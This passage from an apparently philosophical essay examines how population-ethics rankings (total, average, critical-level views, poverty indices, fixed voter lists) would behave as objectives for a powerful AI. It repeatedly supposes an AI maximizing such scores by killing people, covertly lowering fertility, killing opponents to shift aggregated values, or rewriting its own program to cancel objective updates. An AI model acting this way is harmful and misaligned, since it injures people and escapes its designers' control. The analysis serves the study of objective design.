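The repair fails if the welfare-neutral income, which sets the zero point for welfare in euros, is above the poverty line. The dead then all count as non-poor, and killing poor people again reduces measured poverty. Lefebvre and colleagues accept this result, arguing that life at the poverty line would then not be worth living.

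### Counting lost years instead

In *Too Young to Die* (2021), Baland, Cassan and Decerf count the years people lose by dying before a given age and add these to the years people spend in poverty. They don't assign the dead an imaginary income. They argue that if two countries have the same poverty among the living and the same early deaths, it shouldn't matter whether the people who died would have been poor.

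They first show why adding a death rate to a poverty rate isn't enough. In their example, four people have been born in the last two years and two of them are poor. The poor people then die one at a time. The last column below repeats the calculation with more weight on poverty.

| | Poverty among the living | Share who have died early | Equal weights | Weight of 0.6 on poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
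| Both poor people alive | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| One dead | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Both dead | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

With equal weights, the first death raises the index and the second lowers it. With a weight of 0.6 on poverty, an AI that minimized the index would kill both people. The problem arises because the poverty rate leaves the dead out of its denominator, while the death rate keeps them in.

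Baland and colleagues use the same denominator for both. Let *p* be the number of poor people, *f* the number of living people who aren't poor, and *d* the number who have died but would still be below the age threshold. Their index of inherited deprivation is

(*p* + *γd*)/(*f* + *p* + *d*)

where *γ* is the badness of a lost year relative to a year in poverty. They argue that *γ* should be at least 1, since few people would rather be dead than poor. A second version, generated deprivation, replaces *d* with all the years lost through this year's deaths. It needs less historical data and responds faster to a war or an epidemic.

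In Morocco in 1993, 5.8% of people were extremely poor. With a threshold of 50 years and *γ* at 1, Baland and colleagues counted 1.53 million years in poverty and 3.1 million lost years. Dividing their sum by 29.5 million gives a deprivation rate of 15.7%. Gabon had slightly less income poverty than Morocco but more deprivation, because its death rates were much higher. In Botswana, extreme poverty fell by 12% between 1990 and 2001, but HIV killed so many people that generated deprivation hardly changed.

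An AI could still exploit a gap in the index, because deaths after the threshold don't count. With a threshold of 50, if two people in a population of ten are poor and both are over 50, inherited deprivation is 20%, but it falls to 1/9, or 11%, if one of them dies. The AI could also gain by killing people just below the threshold. Suppose a poor 45-year-old would stay poor until 75. Killing her adds 5 lost years and removes 30 years of poverty, so *γ* would have to be above about 6 to deter the AI. Raising the threshold beyond any human lifespan closes the gap, but the index then works much like the floor rule, and an AI would have a reason to prolong lives that people want to end.

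None of this makes the index a bad statistic. Its designers meant it for comparing countries, and a statistical office can't kill people to improve its figures. The age threshold also has the useful side effect of letting deaths from long ago drop out of the index, while an average over whole lives has no such cutoff.

### Do the ancient Egyptians count?

If the AI averages over everyone who ever lives, past people's welfare can affect whether a birth raises or lowers the score, but not whether a death does. Suppose a child would have a life worth 100. The birth raises the average if everyone else who ever lives averages 95, and lowers it if they average 105. New evidence that the ancient Egyptians were happier than historians thought could therefore change the AI's assessment of a birth from good to bad. Parfit thought this absurd. An AI with this objective might well fund research into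 how happy past people were before it settled on a policy for contraception.

The effect could be large. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born, of whom about 8 billion are alive. Many of the others died in childhood. The average life so far may therefore be poor by modern standards, and if so, even a mediocre modern life would raise the average.

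A sum avoids the problem because past lives add the same amount to every outcome. Grill wants to avoid it while keeping an average, on the grounds that people hope future generations will live well but don't particularly hope they will be large. On Grill's view, the AI averages the lifetime welfare of everyone born in a given year and then adds up the years:

V = Σ aₜ

where *aₜ* is the average for people born in year *t*. The Egyptians' years now add a constant, so they no longer affect today's choices.

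Whether this brings back the incentive to kill depends on the years in which a life is counted. In one of Grill's examples, two people are born at the same time, and one lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90. The other, called Cal here, either lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 50 or dies at 70 with 48. His last ten years are mildly good for him, so an acceptable rule should prefer the longer life. The table applies several rules that Grill discusses to this example.

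| When a life counts | Cal dies at 80 | Cal dies at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| In full, in every year the person is alive | 5,600 | 5,730 |
| Spread evenly over the years lived | 70 | 74.6 |
| In the year of death | 70 | 138 |
| In the year halfway between birth and death | 70 | 138 |
| In the year of birth | 70 | 69 |

Only the rule that uses year of birth gives the right answer, because nothing the AI does to Cal now can change when he was born. Under the other rules, Cal's early death moves his low value out of some years or into a year of its own, so the AI gains even though Cal loses.

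The AI can still favor killing one person to benefit another, because a person's welfare counts for less if many others were born in the same year. Suppose Ana was one of 2 people born in her year and Ben one of 200 born in his. Killing Ben, who has 100 units of welfare ahead of him, lowers his year's average by 0.5. If his death gives Ana 2 more units, her year's average rises by 1. The AI would therefore kill Ben to give Ana a fiftieth of what he loses. Birth years are unlikely to differ this much in size in a big population, and Grill suggests averaging over about 31 years of births at a time, which would smooth out the differences further. But differences this large could arise in a small settlement or after a population collapse.

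Adding up years also rewards a long future. The philosopher Thomas Hurka pointed out that this leads to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. On a scale where 1,000 is an extremely good life, 5 million years at 1,000 are worth the same as 5 billion years at 1. An AI might therefore accept much shorter and worse lives for everyone if this made humanity last long enough.

Grill's view is an answer to the Egyptology objection, but it isn't meant to tell an AI whom to keep alive. He thinks the welfare of people who already exist matters in itself and shouldn't depend on how others are doing, so he would restrict averaging to future people with good lives.

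### Can a life get worse after it ends?

So far, the dead have dropped out of comparisons on the assumption that nothing can now change how well their lives went. Some philosophers think later events can change this, and Grill sees no reason to rule that out. If they are right, the AI can raise or lower the values of the dead, and even a plain sum has to take them into account.

Suppose Ana spends 20 years writing a book but dies before it is published, and someone then burns the only manuscript. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished between fulfilling a want, which happens when the wanted thing comes about, and satisfying it, which means the person feels content. Ana can no longer feel anything, but her want can still be fulfilled or defeated. Feinberg concluded that some of a person's interests survive them.

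On George Pitcher's account in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984), which Feinberg adopted, the victim is Ana as she was when alive. The fire makes it true that she spent those 20 years on a book nobody would read. This doesn't require the fire to change the past. Pitcher's comparison was that if the world were destroyed during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, it would already be true during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last American president.

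There are three main objections:

- If welfare consists only of experiences, as hedonists believe, the fire can't affect Ana's welfare at all.
- Fulfilling a desire doesn't always benefit the person who has it. Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger, wanting them to recover, and never hearing of them again. If the stranger recovers years later, it seems odd to say that Parfit's life has gone better. One reply is to count only desires about a person's own life, which would include Ana's book.
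- Ernest Partridge argued in 1981 that interests can't outlive the person who has them, and that people should respect wills and promises to the dead for the sake of the living, who want to be able to rely on them.

An AI that can break a promise to Ana without anyone finding out could be a hard case for Partridge's view. The living wouldn't lose any confidence, so an AI that counts only their interests would have no reason to keep the promise. Many people would think that it still owes Ana something. This seems to me to support Feinberg and Pitcher, although a duty to keep promises that has nothing to do with Ana's welfare could also explain it.

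### What the dead want from an AI

About 109 billion people have died, roughly 14 for every living person. If an AI that satisfies preferences gave each dead person a tenth of the weight of a living one, the dead would still have more weight in total. Many ancient Egyptians wanted offerings at their tombs to continue forever, so the AI might have to return museum pieces to tombs and resume the offerings of bread and beer. It would need Egyptology to find out what the dead wanted.

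In practice, the conflict would be smaller. Most of the dead left no record of their wishes, and many of those wishes were about harvests or children that nobody can now affect. But the surviving records come disproportionately from people who could write or could pay for a monument, so an AI that relied on them would mostly serve past elites.

Counting people's wishes after they die can also reduce how much value a welfare-maximizing AI loses by killing them. Suppose Ben has ten equally important unfulfilled wishes, and four of them, such as seeing his grandchildren, require him to be alive. If his wishes stop counting when he dies, an AI that kills him loses the value of fulfilling all ten. If they still count, it can fulfil the other six after killing him and loses only the value of the four. A designer who wants to respect the dead would need to give much more weight to the wish to go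 on living, or forbid killing separately.

### Should the dead have a vote?

Some proposals would have an AI follow the combined values of a whole society. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the question of whose values to include *standing*. He argues that designers can't have the AI settle this question by consulting society's views, because they must first decide whose views count as society's. In the United States, for example, women gained the vote through a decision by male voters. The same problem arises with the dead, because a poll of the living on whether to include them already excludes them.

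The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Roughly, an extremely advanced AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better, to the extent that their wishes agreed. Baum quotes Yudkowsky as giving this role to "humankind", which could include the dead. Arbital's summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, refers to "currently existing humans", which excludes the dead. They could still have some influence, because the living might want their ancestors' wishes respected. Including the dead directly would be difficult, since the AI would have to work out what, for example, a dead Egyptian farmer would want if the farmer had perfect knowledge, while knowing almost nothing about the farmer.

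Leaving out the dead creates an incentive to kill opponents. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes someone who wants an AI to adopt a particular set of values and kills everyone who disagrees. An AI that follows whoever is alive would then adopt the killer's values. If 60 people in a group of 100 oppose a policy and 40 support it, killing 21 opponents would give the supporters a majority. Baum adds that past genocides have already left Indigenous peoples' values with less weight than they would otherwise have had.

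The designer could prevent future cases by fixing the list of voters when the AI starts and keeping people's votes after they die. The killer would then gain nothing, because the vote would still be 60 to 40. But about 60 million people die each year, so in around 130 years the list would contain some 8 billion dead voters, none of whom could change their minds. If the list never grew, people born later would have no vote.

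A compromise is to borrow Kanbur and Mukherjee's normative lifespan and let each vote lapse when the person would have turned, say, 100. A murdered 30-year-old would keep her vote for another 70 years, and votes from the distant past would disappear. As with the poverty index, the protection is weakest for the old. Killing a 99-year-old opponent removes her vote a year later, though she might have lived and voted for longer.

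## Should the AI's score rise when new people are born?

Whole-life scoring still counts Cal after he dies, but it doesn't settle whether an AI's score should rise when someone new is born. That depends on how the AI combines lifetime values when outcomes contain different numbers of people. A powerful AI would treat births very differently under the total view, the average view and a critical-level view. Below, welfare means lifetime welfare, and zero is the neutral level.

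### The total view

If *N* people have an average lifetime welfare of *Q*, the total view gives the population a value of

V = N × Q

An AI that maximizes total welfare would score a thousand people with a welfare of 100 each at 100,000, and 200,000 people with a welfare of 1 each at 200,000. It would therefore choose the second population, although everyone in it has a life barely worth living.

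Each birth changes the score by the child's welfare minus whatever everyone else loses. If a child's life would be worth 60 and crowding would lower other people's welfare by a total of 40, the score rises by 20. The AI has a reason to keep adding people until the next child's welfare would only equal what everyone else loses.

The main argument for the total view is that if a life is good for the person living it and leaves nobody else worse off, it is hard to see how adding it could make the world worse. The total view also makes the value of a birth independent of how well unaffected people live, so the AI doesn't need to know how well ancient Egyptians lived to value a birth today. And it explains why human extinction would be so bad. *Population Ethics* points out that civilization might flourish for billions of years, and on the total view a catastrophe now would prevent all the welfare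 that future people would have had.

### How mere addition leads to the Repugnant Conclusion

One could reject the total view because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. But Parfit found an argument for that conclusion that doesn't assume the total view. It compares three populations:

| Population | Who is in it | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100 | 100,000 |
| A+ | the same 1,000 at 100, and 1,000 more at 80 | 90 | 180,000 |
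| B | 2,000 people at 92 | 92 | 184,000 |

The move from A to A+ is a "mere addition". It adds people with good lives and affects nobody else, so A+ seems no worse than A. B seems better than A+ because it has a higher total and average, and everyone is equally well off. If B is better than A+, and A+ is no worse than A, then B is better than A.

The same reasoning applies to B. Adding 2,000 people who are somewhat worse off, then sharing the welfare equally at a slightly higher average, gives 4,000 people at about 85. Each round doubles the population and multiplies everyone's welfare by 0.92. After 55 rounds there are about 36 billion billion people at a welfare of about 1. If every step was sound, this population is better than A.

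Two bigger steps are enough to reach the result that made the total view look bad. The first adds 199,000 people at 0.5 to A, which brings the total to 199,500, and the second replaces this population with 200,000 people at 1. The small steps are more persuasive, though. Arrhenius (2000) reports in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* that Parfit himself doubted whether mere addition is harmless when the new people are much worse off than everyone else.

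To resist the argument, one has to hold that adding good lives can make an outcome worse, that equality with a higher average is not an improvement, or that the two comparisons do not combine into a third. The average view and critical-level views both imply the first. The last option creates a particular problem for an AI. If A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A+ is better than A, none of the three is best, and an AI that always moved to a better outcome could keep cycling through them.

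### The average view

On the average view, the value of a population is just

V = Q

The main attraction of averaging welfare is that no number of extra people can make up for a lower average, so 1,000 people with a welfare of 100 are better than any number with a welfare of 1. Another argument for it is that a self-interested person with an equal chance of being anyone in the society they chose would pick the one with the highest average, because that average is their expected welfare. This argument assumes that the person will exist whichever society they choose, but when an AI decides about births, whether someone will exist depends on the decision.

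An AI that maximized average welfare would try to prevent the birth of anyone whose welfare would be below the average. If 1,000 people each had a welfare of 100, adding a child with a welfare of 99 would lower the score, even though that child would have a wonderful life. The AI would also have no reason to keep the population large. It would rate one person at 100 above ten billion people at 99.9.

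An AI that maximizes average welfare would also sometimes choose to create misery. Suppose it must add either six people at 80 or one person at −10 to a population of 1,000 people at 100. Adding the six happy people lowers the average to about 99.88, while adding the unhappy person lowers it to about 99.89, so the AI would create the person with the bad life. Arrhenius uses the term *Sadistic Conclusion* for the claim that, when nobody else is affected, adding people with negative welfare can be better than adding people with positive welfare.

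If existing people are miserable, an AI that maximizes average welfare may even raise its score by adding more miserable people rather than nobody. In a world with one person at −100, adding a million people at −99 would raise the average almost to −99. Parfit imagined a world in which sadistic tyrants torment most people and truthfully promise to torment the victims' children slightly less. The average view implies that it would be better to have the children.

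This may matter in practice if the AI counts animals. When the AI can't affect a large population, the average view values a new life almost exactly as a critical-level view would with the critical level set at that population's average welfare. Mogensen notes that wild animals make up the vast majority of those who have ever lived on Earth, and that there is some reason to fear their lives are bad on average. If they are, an average-view AI could count a human life that is not worth living as a gain, so long as it is less bad than a typical wild animal's. Whether wild animals' lives are bad is very uncertain, which is a problem if the AI's policy on births depends on the answer.

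### Can the two be combined?

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a compromise in which each extra person matters less than the one before. A population's value is its average welfare multiplied by a function of its size, f(N) = 1 + k + k² + … + k^(N−1), where *k* is between 0 and 1. The rule behaves like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones, because f(N) approaches a ceiling as N grows.

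The compromise keeps the average view's worst feature, which is that adding an unhappy person can score higher than adding people whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius takes *k* = 0.9 and a world with one person at 100. Adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94.

The philosopher Theodore Sider constructed a rule that discounts individual people's welfare instead of population size. It ranks everyone with positive welfare from best-off to worst-off and multiplies the first person's welfare by 1, the second's by *k*, the third's by *k*², and so on. It ranks people with negative welfare separately. Under this rule, adding a happy person never lowers the score. But with *k* = 0.5, two people at 10 are worth 10 + 5 = 15, while one at 16 and one at 0 are worth 16. An AI using this rule would therefore take everything from one person even if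 the other gained only a little more than half of it. Sider did not endorse the rule, for reasons like this.

### Critical levels

A critical-level view subtracts a constant *c* from each person's welfare before adding:

V = Σ (wᵢ − c) = N × (Q − c)

With *c* at 5, the AI would encourage the births of people whose welfare would be above 5 and prevent the births of people below it, including some whose lives would be worth living. Adding the 200,000 people at 1 would now lower its score by 800,000, so the Repugnant Conclusion in its original form doesn't follow.

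A positive critical level also favours long lives. Under the total view, one life worth 10 is as good as two shorter lives worth 5 each. With *c* at 5, the long life adds 5 to the score and the two short ones add nothing. Some people welcome this result because it gives an AI a reason not to treat a series of brief lives as equal to a full one. Critical-level views also differ from the average view in that how well unaffected people live doesn't change which outcome is better.

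However, subtracting 5 for each person again leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding one person at −10 changes the score by −15, while adding ten people at 3 changes it by −20, so an AI that had to do one or the other would create the person who suffers. Arrhenius shows that a stronger version also holds: for any population in which everyone has a bad life, some population in which everyone has a good life scores lower. For example, a thousand people at −100 score −105,000, and 105,001 people at 4 score −105,001.

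Raising *c* makes this worse, while lowering it brings back something close to the Repugnant Conclusion. With *c* at 5, a thousand people at welfare 100 score 95,000, and any population of more than 950,000 people at 5.1 scores higher. Whether this is repugnant depends on how good a life at 5.1 is. If it is very good, the result seems harmless, but then the AI counts many good lives below 5 as losses.

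One option is to replace the single critical level with a range, say from 0 to 10. One outcome is then better than another only if it scores higher at every critical level in the range. A birth at 4 makes the world neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good as before. This avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion, and *Population Ethics* judges that it seems less open to severe objections than the other options. The drawback is that 1,000 people at 100 are no longer better than a vast population at 1, because the two outcomes are incomparable.

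A maximizing AI needs a rule for choosing between incomparable outcomes, and the natural rule, that it may choose either, gives it too much freedom. Suppose it creates a person with a welfare of 5 in a way that lowers Ana's by 3. This is a gain of 2 at a critical level of 0 and a loss of 8 at a critical level of 10, so the outcomes are incomparable. The AI may then make Ana worse off as long as it creates someone in the same step, although it would not otherwise be allowed to lower her welfare by 3.

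### How many people would each AI create?

The total view doesn't require an AI to create as many people as it can. Suppose an AI can choose how many people will live and has enough resources to keep a million people at zero welfare. Suppose a person with *r* times the resources needed for zero welfare has a welfare of 5 × ln *r*, so each doubling of a person's resources adds about 3.5.

| Objective | People created | Share of resources each | Welfare each |
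|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | about 368,000 | 2.7 | 5 |
| Critical level of 5 | about 135,000 | 7.4 | 10 |
| Average view | 1 | 1,000,000 | 69 |

The total-view AI stops at 368,000 because adding another person would then take more welfare from the existing people than the new person would gain. In general, it chooses the share that yields the most welfare per unit of resources. It therefore creates lives barely worth living only if they produce the most welfare from the available resources.

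Mogensen discusses the economist Robin Hanson's picture of a future economy run by computer emulations of human brains, in which copies that exist for only minutes or hours do most of the work. A total-view AI that could create such minds might rate this future very highly because the copies would be numerous and cheap. With a positive critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the AI would count nearly every copy as a loss, since so short a life can't contain much welfare. Changing this one constant in the objective could turn an AI that would build this economy into one that would try to prevent it.

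### Why every ranking has a bad result

Arrhenius proved in 2000 that if a ranking of populations by welfare meets three reasonable conditions, it implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions, two of which are the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions.

The conflict comes from how to value each extra life that is only just worth living as more such lives are added. If each adds the same positive amount, enough of them will outweigh any number of excellent lives, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. If each subtracts something, enough of them will be worse than one life of suffering, which is the Sadistic Conclusion. The amount can instead shrink towards zero, but Ng's method of doing this also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, and Sider's gives almost no weight to the welfare of the worse-off.

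Sakamoto (2024), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, gives a short proof of a related theorem. It shows that no ranking can meet all six of these conditions:

1. Adding people with positive welfare is never worse than adding people with negative welfare. This rules out the Sadistic Conclusion.
2. For at least one happy population, there is some low positive level at which no number of people would be better. This rules out the Repugnant Conclusion.
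3. Sharing the same total equally among the same people is never worse.
4. If two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one with the higher welfare is better.
5. Rankings are continuous, so that a tiny change in welfare doesn't cause a sudden jump in how populations of given sizes compare.
6. If one person at zero joins a happy population, a large enough improvement in the others' lives can make up for any harm this does to the ranking.

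The conflict appears in an example that starts with 1,000 people at 100. Condition 6 implies that some improved version of this population is at least as good as the original, even with an extra person at zero. Suppose the improved version has 1,000 people at 110.

The next step is to compare adding that one person at zero with adding millions at zero. By condition 1, adding one person at a tiny positive level is at least as good as adding millions at a tiny negative level, and adding millions at a tiny positive level is at least as good as adding one at a tiny negative level. As these levels shrink to zero, condition 5 makes the two additions equally good. So the AI can add 109,999,000 people at zero without making things worse than if it had added only one.

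There are now 110 million people with a total welfare of 110,000. Sharing this equally puts everyone at 0.001, which is no worse by condition 3. Raising everyone to 0.002 is better by condition 4. So 110 million people at 0.002 are better than 1,000 at 100. The same steps work for any happy starting population and any positive welfare level, however low, which contradicts condition 2.

Arrhenius later weakened the conditions, which makes such a theorem harder to escape. *One more axiological impossibility theorem* (2009) concerns the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the population ranked above the happy one also includes people who suffer. *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (2011) drops the requirement that a theory avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and a contradiction still follows. So accepting the Repugnant Conclusion isn't enough to satisfy all of people's other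 intuitions about populations.

### Two ways to escape the proof

Sakamoto also constructs rankings that avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion. These rankings keep most or all of the axioms economists usually require, such as treating people impartially and counting it as an improvement when someone gains and nobody loses. Each ranking drops one of the last two conditions above.

The first drops condition 6. Its score adds a function of total welfare that can't exceed a ceiling to something close to a geometric mean, which multiplies everyone's welfare together and takes the *N*th root, where *N* is the number of people. If anyone is at or below zero, the second part is zero. If the ceiling is 1 and the first part is *T*/(1 + *T*), where *T* is total welfare, a trillion people at 100 score about 101. Adding one person whose life is exactly neutral drops the score to just under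 1, so an AI with this objective would accept enormous losses in welfare to prevent that birth. It would also rank a world containing only one person, at 1, above the world with the trillion happy people and the neutral one, because the smaller world scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

The second drops continuity. It ranks populations by their negative lives and uses the positive ones only to break ties. An AI using it would give up a billion happy births to avoid one life at −0.001. Since any large group of children will include someone whose life goes badly, the AI would in practice oppose almost all births.

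Sakamoto presents the first solution as a class of acceptable rankings in the abstract but calls these results "unacceptable" in the body of the paper, and I think the second judgment is right. The impossibility returns with somewhat stronger versions of the two conclusions. That leaves a choice between critical-level rankings, which rank enough people just above the critical level over any happy population, and rankings in which the value of adding someone depends on how well unaffected people live. An AI using the second kind would again need to know how well the Egyptians lived.

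### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Some philosophers respond by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers agreed on a more modest claim, that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. They also agreed that other properties of a theory may be decisive, and that we have no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent just because the conclusion follows from so many plausible principles. They did not endorse the conclusion, the total view or any population policy, and they disagreed about why they held their shared position.

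Intuitions about huge populations of people with lives barely worth living may be unreliable. People can't picture billions of lives, and they are bad at adding up many small amounts. They may imagine living in each population and choose the one they would prefer. They may also hear "barely worth living" as "not worth living". That last mistake seems likely to me, because Parfit's well-known illustration was a life of nothing but muzak and potatoes, which some philosophers think would be bad for the person living it.

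Another reason is that views usually thought to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion imply something similar when the AI adds people to an existing population. Suppose a million people have a welfare of −10 and the AI can't help them. Adding 1,000 people at 100 raises the average to −9.89, and adding 12,000 people at 0.1 raises it to −9.88. The average view therefore favours adding the 12,000, whose combined welfare is 1,200, over the 1,000, whose combined welfare is 100,000. The total view does better here because it favours the 1,000. Sakamoto replies that such results aren't necessarily counterintuitive, but it is hard to see why someone who finds the original conclusion repugnant would accept this one.

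Zuber and colleagues also note that the vast population in Parfit's example may never be possible, so theories that differ about it may give the same answer in every real decision. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, likewise argue that the theorems are less of a problem for policy than many people think. This is more reassuring for governments, whose options are limited, than for an AI that could create minds with few resources and settle other planets. The more such an AI can do, the more of the philosophers' cases become real options.

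Parfit came to think it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley concluded instead that AI designers should make objectives uncertain rather than choose one ranking.

### How ordinary people rank populations

A designer might try to settle this question by asking the public. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants recruited online in the United States.

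In the first three experiments, participants were asked what share of people would have to be happy for a world to be better than no world at all. When happiness felt like falling in love and suffering felt like torture, the average answer was about 76%. Torture may simply be more intense than falling in love, so participants in a later experiment were told that both experiences were mild and exactly equal in strength. The average fell to 62%, but the most common answer was 51%, and more than a third of participants said 50% or 51%. So people on average give suffering extra weight, but many weigh the two equally, as the total view does.

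Two experiments asked participants to rate the addition of one person to a world from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no difference. In a world of ten billion people with neutral lives, they rated adding an extremely happy person 4.74 and an extremely unhappy person 3.14. In an empty world, the ratings were 5.64 and 2.38. Participants thought creating a happy person was about as good as creating an unhappy one was bad, which counts against some philosophers' claim that people are intuitively neutral about creating happy people.

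The other four compared whole civilizations. The researchers told participants to assume there would be no overcrowding or shortage of resources.

| Choice | Average preference |
|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 equally happy people | 10,000 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion equally happy people | 1 billion, slightly |
| 4,000 people at 60 or 6,000 at 40 (equal totals) | 4,000 at 60 |
| 1,000 people at 100 or 100,000 at 90 | 100,000 at 90 |
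| 1,000 people at 100 or 100,000 at 70 | no clear preference |
| 1,000 people at 100 or 1 billion at 50 | 1,000 at 100 |
| 1,000 people at −100, or those 1,000 plus 1,000 more at −90 | the larger group |

No single rule in this section fits all these answers. Those in the fourth row contradict the average view, and those in the sixth contradict the total view. In the last row, people chose to add a thousand lives of near-maximal suffering because it improved the average, yet participants asked in general terms said such an addition would be bad. Answers also moved towards the total view when participants were told to think carefully instead of following their gut.

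Confusion may explain some of these results. In the experiment with equal totals, only 47% of participants recognized that the totals were equal, although those who got the arithmetic right showed the same preference. Several participants said they still worried about overcrowding despite the instructions. The experiments are good evidence that people care about both totals and averages, but they are a poor basis for an AI's objective. An AI that learned its ranking from the last row would create misery that the same people reject when the question is worded differently.

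### From a ranking to forced births

These views only rank outcomes, so none of them implies that anyone may force Ana to have a child or stop her from having one. A ranking would justify coercion only if combined with the claim that an agent should always bring about the best available outcome, by whatever means. Philosophers call this claim *consequentialism*, and one can hold the total view without it. Mogensen, for example, assumes that the ranking of outcomes has some bearing on what people ought to do, without assuming that it is the only consideration. Someone with that view can think the world would be better with another happy child in it and still think the decision is Ana's.

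An AI that maximizes a population ranking has no such gap, because its designers made the ranking its objective. Whether it uses coercion then depends only on how much welfare the coercion would take away. Suppose there are 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 100, and one possible child, and that coercion would lower the combined welfare of the parents and everyone else. The table gives the largest loss at which the AI would still gain by coercing people.

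| Objective | Child at 3 | Child at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | forces the birth if the cost is below 3 | forces the birth if the cost is below 60 |
| Average view | forbids the birth if the cost is below about 97 | forbids the birth if the cost is below about 40 |
| Critical level of 5 | forbids the birth if the cost is below 2 | forces the birth if the cost is below 55 |

Defenders of the total view can fairly reply that forced pregnancy is terrible for the woman and frightening for everyone else, so the harm will often exceed the gain. That is a good argument about human governments, but a capable AI could reduce the harm by hiding what it does. If it made contraceptives slightly less reliable, or put something in the water that reduced fertility, people might blame bad luck. The objective counts only the unhappiness that coercion causes, not the coercion itself.

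Suppose a large population with low welfare already exists, and the AI ranks a smaller, happier one above it. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, point out that moving to the smaller population might involve letting people die out, or even genocide. They conclude that an AI's objective should score the whole transition, including the starting state and the action, not just the outcome. The objective could then treat a voluntary fall in births differently from a forced one, although the designer would still have to decide how much worse the forced one is.

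People seem to judge whether a world is good separately from whether to create it. In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues found that participants required a higher share of happy people to press a button that would create a world than to call such a world good. The researchers also suggest that people may see creating an unhappy person as forbidden and creating a happy one as good but optional, though they didn't test this. An AI that followed that pattern would never force a birth for the child's sake.

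The choice of ranking would still matter if the AI were forbidden to coerce anyone, because its advice on housing, childcare or the price of fertility treatment would affect how many children people choose to have. If a policy that made housing cheaper led to 10,000 more people being born, each with a welfare of 3, and had no other effects, a total-view AI would count it as a gain of 30,000, and an AI with a critical level of 5 would count it as a loss of 20,000.

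## Can the AI count only people who already exist?

The total, average and critical-level views all put a value on adding someone to the population, so each can reward an AI for forcing births or preventing them. A designer might try to avoid this by counting only people who already exist. Hibbard's agent works from a fixed list of the humans alive when it makes its model of the world, so people born later don't count.

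Hibbard chose a fixed list so that the agent would gain nothing by creating people who are easy to please. Suppose 1,000 people give a future an average rating of 0.6. If the agent counted everyone alive in that future, it could create 9,000 people who rate everything at 1. The average would rise to 0.96, although the original 1,000 would be no better off. With a fixed list, the average would stay at 0.6 because the new people's ratings wouldn't count.

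### People who are not on the list

An AI that counts only people who already exist ignores the interests of anyone born later. Suppose it adds up the welfare of everyone alive on a cut-off date, including Ana and Ben. If a cheap industrial process would raise Ana's welfare by 0.01 but leave waste that gives 1,000 people born later lives at a welfare of −10, the AI would use the process, because its score would rise by 0.01. It would also raise its score by killing someone born after the cut-off date if that person's kidney could give Ben another year of life at a welfare of 5.

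About 130 million people are born each year, so an AI that counted only people alive when it started would, within a decade, give no weight to more than a billion children. Once everyone it counted had died, an AI that adds up their welfare would have no reason to prefer one action to another. Hibbard's agent could still choose, because it could keep consulting its models of the original people. But Hibbard thinks people would regard it as a catastrophe if AI ran the world to serve the original people's old values, and compares this to running today's world on the prejudices of past centuries.

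Ratings give later people some indirect protection. If a third of the people on the list would each lower their rating by 0.3 on seeing that future children suffer, the average falls by 0.1, and the AI gains from harming the children only if this benefits the listed people enough to raise the average by more than 0.1. The protection is much weaker if the AI measures how well the listed people's lives go, since harm that happens after they die, or that they never hear about, may not affect their welfare.

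### Updating the list

Hibbard therefore has the agent redefine its objective regularly, perhaps at every step. This includes people born later, but it also brings back the conflict between today's objective and tomorrow's, which Hibbard had avoided by keeping the dead on the list. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal are on today's list, and the AI will add Dia when she is born next year. The AI has a single dose of medicine that could raise Ana's welfare by 1 today or Dia's by 10 next year. Only Ana counts today, so the AI uses the dose now, even though saving it would be better under next year's objective. The AI has the same reason to spend other resources on the people already listed before anyone new joins.

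The AI may also have a reason to prevent Dia's birth. Suppose that next year it can provide 120 units of welfare and will divide them equally among everyone then on its list. Ana, Ben and Cal will get 40 each if Dia isn't born and 30 each if she is. Today's list includes only those three, so the AI counts her birth as a loss of 30 and prevents it unless it benefits them by more than 30 in some other way. A permanently fixed list doesn't create this incentive, because the AI can let Dia be born and give her nothing.

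An AI that can change its own program could more directly cancel the update. Dai (2010), in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, describes how an AI that tries to satisfy people's preferences could come to do this. Dai starts from a question asked on a utilitarian forum in 2007, which was whether it would be easier to change people's preferences if the aim is to make them match the world. The answer depends on whose preferences count.

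| Whose preferences count | What the AI can gain from |
|---|---|
| Everyone who exists at any point in history | creating people who are easy to satisfy, or persuading people to want less |
| Everyone alive when the AI makes a decision | freezing the list before it changes |
| Everyone alive on one fixed date | neglecting people born later |

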